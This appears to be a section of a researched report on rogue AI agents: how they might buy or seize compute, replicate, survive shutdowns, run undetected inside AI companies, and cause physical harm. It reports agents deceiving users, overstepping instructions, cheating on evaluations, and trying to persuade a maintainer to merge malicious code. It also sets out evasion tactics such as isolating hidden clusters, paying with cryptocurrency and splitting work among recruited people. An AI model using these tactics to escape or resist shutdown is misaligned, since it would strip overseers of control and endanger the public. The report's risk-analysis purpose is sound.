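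The counterargument was that agents could get help from people. They could recruit someone to buy GPUs in a shop, have deliveries sent to intermediaries, or set up a company that looks like an ordinary AI start-up. If some countries tightened their rules, others might keep theirs loose to attract business. Cryptocurrency also makes the payments harder to block. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that an agent that can acquire it can in effect acquire resources in general. For that reason, tests of self-replication have included setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

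Some of those who took the threat seriously agreed with the skeptics that governments could keep rogue agents off most of the world's chips, but doubted that anyone could keep them off every chip. On that view, payment controls would reduce the maximum number of rogue agents, perhaps a great deal, but not to zero.

### Scarce hardware and a small share of it

The largest models need far more hardware than the single GPU that was enough in the laboratory tests. Developers rarely publish the size of their models, but one with ten trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 125 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per GPU per hour, the $200 million a year that could support at least 11,000 small agents would run only about 90 copies of such a model, though each copy could handle many tasks at once. Most of these chips are in data centres, whose owners lose money when someone uses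 them without permission and so have good reason to notice.

A rogue agent could need less computing power if it ran on a smaller model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that small open-weight models are improving quickly, and that a capable system might switch to another model or use distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. But a population of small models would face defenders with much larger ones. If the best models find and fix most of the flaws that weaker models can exploit, a rogue agent will have fewer machines to break into.

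However, owners might not install those fixes. Most owners of machines infected with Code Red had still not patched them when the worm came back.

Sceptics also expect rogue agents to hold a tiny share of the world's computing power. The figures above support this, since 11,000 to 23,000 GPUs would be around 0.1% of Guan and colleagues' estimate of recent data-centre shipments. If chip production keeps growing faster than the market for fraud, the share will fall further.

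Having fewer chips would limit some dangers more than others. To take over from human institutions, rogue agents would presumably have to keep pace with the leading developers, and they almost certainly couldn't do that with a thousandth of the chips. But they wouldn't have to keep pace to wipe a hospital's records. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and 11,000 GPUs could run many times that number if a small model were good enough.

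The share could also matter if developers agreed to slow down, because rogue agents might keep improving in the meantime and make a pause harder to sustain. The counterargument is that governments able to enforce a pause could also restrict the chip supply. That seems right for large purchases, but a hidden cluster is harder to find than a few well-known companies.

### Shutting down every copy

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. This is too strong as a general claim. Like a worm, a population of hidden clusters shrinks when it loses members faster than it replaces them, and shutdowns can cause this even if they never reach every copy at once.

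Getting rid of the last copies is much harder. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one. On average, ten would survive. If finding one cluster doesn't affect the odds of finding another, the chance of finding them all is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Real clusters would hardly be independent, though, because they would run the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. A clue that exposes one could expose hundreds. To avoid this, the agents would have to give each cluster its own security arrangements and keep the connections between clusters hidden for months. Adding agents could help with this work but would also leave more traces.

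### Rogue agents inside AI companies

An agent that stayed inside an AI company would not have to buy chips, because the company already has them. METR studied this possibility in February and March 2026 with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examines rogue deployments, which it defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

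A METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model found that about one copy of a frontier model could run there unnoticed. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected the company to catch such a model within days, or weeks at most, if it tried to do anything substantial. The model would also have had trouble copying its own weights out of the company, because Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to model weights.

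METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. The researcher at Anthropic compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and its best internal models did little better than chance at identifying which were effective. Agents may find it hard to learn to hide by trial and error, because the first serious mistake can end the attempt.

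In its report, quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR warns that rogue deployments could become harder to stop in the near future unless alignment, security and monitoring improve.

The events at OpenAI a few months later fit both parts of the assessment. The agents' control of the package server was more than a minimal foothold, but they lost it when staff acted. OpenAI still needed days to find the last version, and could need considerably longer if agents had prepared for a shutdown.

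Later assessments have not settled how far the risk has grown. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if rule-breaking attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. In October 2026, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported that a METR pilot exercise had found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has patched.

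### Taking resources to finish a task

According to METR, agents have a motive to seek extra computing power because it can help them complete tasks. They usually work within a computing budget, and their training rewards them for completing tasks. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to finish it, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

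Other evidence is consistent with this. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' real coding tasks, about once in 400 tasks the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute likewise described the deception in its tests as a by-product of pursuing the task.

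An agent that takes chips only to finish a task can use only a limited number of them and has no reason to keep running once the task is done. The selling program in the Flash Crash had a similar limit, because its order was for a fixed amount. An agent that sought resources for their own sake would have no such limit.

Some tasks, such as making as much money as possible or keeping a service available, have no stopping point either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to balance the load on a running service, and a harsher version in which an automated process kept scaling down what they had deployed. An agent that copies itself in such a test may be protecting itself or just doing its job, and we can't tell which from the copying alone.

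METR has called for independent investigations into the motives behind serious incidents. It had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Knowing the motive would help predict whether an agent would stop on its own, but wouldn't help much against a person who deliberately tells an agent to spread.

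Motives could also shift over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that copies better at earning money and avoiding detection would displace the others. This requires copies to differ and to pass on their differences. If all the agents run the same unmodified weights, selection can act on little besides the notes and instructions they hand to their successors.

### Harm that needs factories, laboratories or vehicles

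A rogue agent can wipe data, steal money or shut down a company's computers using only the hardware it already runs on. Such harm can be enormous, as with NotPetya, and it can reach the physical world through systems people depend on, such as emergency call centres. Harm that requires making or moving things is slower, because someone has to obtain materials, operate machines and fix what goes wrong. Even a thousand more copies of an agent can't get a factory built in a week.

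An agent could get around some of these bottlenecks by hiring workers, deceiving a supplier about what an order is for, or persuading someone with access to a building to do it a favour. So far agents have a poor record as managers. 80,000 Hours describes a real shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs, the firm behind the vending test, put under an AI's control. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

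People can also refuse what an agent asks. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents tried to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code, and the maintainer refused. One refusal is weak evidence of how often people would give in, especially if an agent can ask thousands of them.

A large physical project is riskier for the agent because it needs many people at once. If it involves 50 people and each has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With ten people, it is about 60%. An agent could improve these odds by giving each person a small, innocent-looking part of the work, but then it would have to coordinate the parts itself, and long-term planning is one of agents' weakest skills.

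Lack of expertise is becoming less of an obstacle. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts had to get a robot dog to perform various tasks. The team with Claude's help got more done, and faster, than the team without it. An agent could presumably guide hired workers in the same way, but the workers would still need the robot.

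An agent might also take over machines that other people have built and connected to a network. It would then need no factory or workforce of its own, and it would be limited by how many vehicles, laboratories and industrial plants accept remote commands without a person checking them.
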